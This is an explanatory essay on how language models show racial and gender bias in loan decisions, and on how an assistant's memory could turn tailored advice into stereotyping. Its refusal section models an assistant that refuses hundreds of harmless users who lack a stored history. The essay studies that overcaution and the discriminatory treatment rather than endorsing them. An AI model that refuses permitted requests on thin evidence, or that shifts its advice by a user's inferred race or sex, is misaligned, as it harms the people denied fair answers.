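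The gaps were larger for riskier loans. An approval cutoff could produce this pattern even if a model penalized every Black applicant equally. Suppose it adds 2 percentage points to the estimated risk of anyone with a distinctly Black name and recommends refusing anyone above 8%. An applicant with a 3% risk gets the loan under either name, but one with a 7% risk gets it only under a white name.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) took real applications from the records that US mortgage lenders must file, changed the neighbourhood, and gave them to four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and a version of Llama adapted to finance. Three of the four refused applications from mostly minority areas significantly more often than financially identical ones from White areas. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points. With a gap that large, a model that refused 20% of applications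 with an address in a White area would refuse about 41% of those with an address in a mostly minority area.

These models are well behind the best current ones, and Bowen and colleagues' tests date from 2025 or earlier, so neither study shows how large the gaps are in today's strongest models. The results still matter to lenders, who may prefer a small open model because it is cheap and they can run it on their own computers. Bartlett and colleagues found no discrimination in approvals by online mortgage lenders using conventional software. A lender that replaced such software with one of these models could bring back a form of unequal treatment it had eliminated.

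### Whether extra facts shrink the gap

According to the noise formula, a decision-maker with a false belief about a group should rely on that belief less as information about the individual improves. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tests this most directly. In its experiment, language models recommended an interest rate or decided whether to approve a mortgage. They got only the applicant's credit score and race in a simple version, and more information about the applicant in an expanded version. Interest rates differed by race in a larger share of cases in the simple version, and the differences were larger.

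Extra facts did shrink the gap in interest rates, as the formula predicts, but the direction of the gap varied between models. In the simple version, a model called Command R favoured Black applicants by a wide margin. A single belief about who is risky can't explain opposite gaps in different models. It seems more likely that some developers have trained their models to avoid disadvantaging minorities, and that this training sometimes overcorrects when a model has little other information.

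Extra facts don't remove the gap, though. The four models in *Hidden in the Reasons* had real application data, and the gap still reached 20.6 points. The formula describes a decision-maker who gives each fact a consistent weight, which language models often don't do. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) gave language models loan data from several regions, with the tables converted into text in various formats. Differences in treatment between men and women changed with the format, although the facts about each applicant stayed the same. A credit-scoring regression doesn't have this problem because the table's layout doesn't affect its result.

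Some kinds of extra information can make decisions less fair. In *Accept or Deny?*, putting eight example decisions in the prompt sometimes created significant gaps in how often good payers from different groups got a loan. Some models adapted to finance also had larger gaps between men and women. This doesn't contradict the noise formula, because example decisions and financial texts aren't facts about the applicant. They show a model how lenders have treated people, and the model may copy that treatment, including the unfair parts.

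Researchers disagree about whether instructions reduce the racial gaps. Bowen and colleagues found that simple changes to the prompt reduced them with little downside. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, telling models to avoid bias did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. The studies used different models, and a model may follow an instruction about race when the application states the applicant's race, but fail to apply it when the application suggests race through a neighbourhood. A lender can't assume that an instruction that worked in one study will work with its own model and forms.

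The models had to choose a reason for each refusal from a standard list, as lenders do. Telling them to avoid bias also widened the gap between groups in how often they chose the vague reason "Other". An applicant refused for high debt can pay some of it off, and one whose income was recorded wrongly can dispute the record, but an applicant refused for "Other" doesn't know what to fix or dispute. An audit of approval rates alone would miss this problem.

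Leaving out the cue is a simpler remedy. When Bowen and colleagues removed race from the applications, the models' recommendations correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, however, the models' stated grounds for refusal matched those of real lenders poorly. A model can reach similar decisions for different reasons. Agreement with past lenders is also a weak standard, because lenders were sometimes wrong and a model that agrees with them may repeat their mistakes.

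Repayment records are a better standard, and Nubank's experiments give some idea of how general language models perform by that measure. Braithwaite and colleagues replaced their own transaction model with GPT-2 and two versions of Qwen3. All three were slightly worse at ranking borrowers than the model trained only on transactions. Much of the difference arose because the general models processed each transaction as ordinary text and so had room for fewer of them. Revolut had more success using a pretrained model only to interpret transaction descriptions, which raised the AUC for credit scoring by 2.8%.

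### Advice from an assistant that remembers

An assistant can pick up clues about a user without asking. She may mention her job or her children, and her spelling and choice of topics may hint at her age, sex or schooling. An assistant with a memory can use all of this months later. Bank records reveal sex quite accurately, and language models change their loan recommendations because of a name, so it would be surprising if such clues never changed an assistant's advice. But conversations differ from bank records, and the loan studies gave the model each application with no earlier history, so we can't use their figures to estimate how large the effects on advice would be.

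An invented example can help distinguish useful tailoring from stereotyping. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men each ask an assistant what to do with $10,000 of savings, and that 60 of the women and 40 of the men need the money soon. Those who need it soon should keep it in a savings account, and the others should invest it. The table compares four ways of choosing the answer, assuming that a guess about a person's sex is equally accurate whether or not they need the money soon.

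| What the assistant goes by | Right answers, everyone | Right answers, women who should invest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (picks an answer at random) | 50% | 50% |
| A guess at the user's sex that is right 90% of the time | 58% | 10% |
| The user's actual sex | 60% | 0% |
| When the user needs the money | 100% | 100% |

An assistant that used the guess about sex would be right more often. But the gain is small, and using the guess harms the 40 women who should invest and the 40 men who should not. Making the guess more accurate adds only two points overall and leaves these people even worse off. The profile then describes users' sex more accurately, but sex is the wrong thing to profile. In the same way, the lender overcharged the renter in group A because most renters belonged to group B.

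An assistant that remembers a woman is buying a flat next spring should use that fact when it advises her about money. A reasonable test of this tailoring is whether a man with the same plans would get the same advice. Once the assistant knows when she needs the money, her sex adds nothing in this example, so an answer that still changes with her sex relies on a stereotype. The test is harder to apply where a trait matters in its own right, as sex and age do for many medical questions, because an assistant that ignored them there would give worse advice.

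An assistant can also ask its user for the information it needs. A lender learns little by asking an applicant whether she will repay, since everyone has a reason to say yes, but someone who wants advice about her savings has no reason to lie about when she needs them. One question would take the assistant from the first row of the table to the last. Guessing at traits is therefore harder to justify for an assistant than for a lender, at least when a relevant question is easy to ask and the user is willing to answer.

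Better information about users also need not leave anyone worse off. In lending, lowering the predicted risk for some people raises it for others, but advice doesn't have this tradeoff. If the assistant learns when each of the 200 people needs the money, it can give all of them the right answer. In this respect, the optimists have a stronger case for assistants than for lending.

### What the records can't correct

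The argument that richer data makes decisions fairer is weaker for AI assistants than for lenders, because assistants get less feedback. Nubank finds out within about six months which customers fell behind, and Revolut within twelve, so both can compare a new profile with the old one on the same people. Their records leave out those who were refused, but they do show who fell behind, which neither the bank nor the customer can dispute. An assistant that advises someone to keep her money in a savings account usually gets no such record. She may never know that investing would have suited her better, and if she finds out years later, she is unlikely to tell the assistant.

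The company could use ratings, complaints or return visits instead, but these measure whether people are content. Suppose the assistant tells women to use a savings account, which is right for 60% of them, and half of those who get the wrong answer notice and complain. Only 20% complain, so the company could reasonably conclude from its log that the advice was right for 80% and that its profile works well. If the assistant also rarely tells women to invest, the company has few records of how they respond to that advice, much like the lender that stopped lending to app workers.

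Feedback of this kind resembles Revolut's prediction of who will open a message. A model can learn from it because it is a real outcome, but it measures something the company wants. Some uses of an assistant can be tested properly. When an assistant writes a program, the user can run it to see whether it works, so a company could check whether remembering a user's habits leads to better code. Advice on money, health or careers can rarely be checked this way, and stereotypes could do the most damage in those subjects.

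### When an assistant decides whether to refuse

Refusing requests is the part of an assistant's work that most resembles lending. An assistant may decline a question because the answer could help someone do harm, so in effect it judges how risky the person is and applies a cutoff. Asking users about themselves doesn't solve the problem here, because someone who means harm has a reason to lie.

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask an assistant about dangerous doses of a medicine, and 20 of them mean harm (a risk of 2%). The assistant then gains a memory. It holds long records of what looks like clinical work for 500 users, only one of whom means harm. The other 500 include new users, people who keep memory switched off and people who never talk about their jobs. Nineteen of these users mean harm (a risk of 3.8%).

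| Assistant refuses above a risk of | Harmless people refused, no memory | Harmless people refused, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 980 | 481 |
| 3% | 0 | 481 |

With memory, the strict assistant answers 499 harmless people it had refused because it had little information about them. The lenient assistant starts refusing 481 harmless people who used to get an answer. The lending result carries over, and so does the thin-file problem, since the people who lose out are those without a record. They also have a reason to let the assistant remember more about them than they would like, just as the 6% borrower had a reason to share bank records once others began to.

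This case is worse than lending for two reasons. First, a bank's payment records are hard to fake, but anyone can falsely tell an assistant for weeks that they are a nurse. Second, a lender learns what happened to the people it accepted, while the company behind an assistant seldom learns what someone did with an answer. The company could therefore treat people without a record as dangerous for a long time without getting the evidence that would show whether the 3.8% estimate is too high.

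### How to test an assistant's memory

A researcher could put the same questions to the same assistant with its memory on and off. In the savings example, this would show that the answers change, but not whether they change because the assistant used the stored detail about the flat or because it inferred the user's sex. To separate the two, the researcher would also need to compare pairs of stored histories that differ only in a cue such as a name or dialect, like the paired applications in the loan studies. A third comparison would use pairs that differ only in a relevant fact, such as when the person needs the money.

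A well-behaved assistant would give the same answer to the first pair and different answers to the second. An assistant that ignored its memory would pass the first comparison and fail the second, so a study that reported only the first could make a useless memory look fair. The researcher should also judge the answers against a standard set in advance, because two users can get different answers that are equally good, or the same answer when it is right for only one of them.

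In the loan studies, presenting the same facts in a different format changed how language models treated men and women, so a test with a single wording could show a gap that disappears with another wording, or miss a real one. Each comparison would therefore need many wordings of the same question. It would also need separate results for users with short and long histories, because the noise formula implies that a stereotype should matter most when the assistant has little other information about the person.
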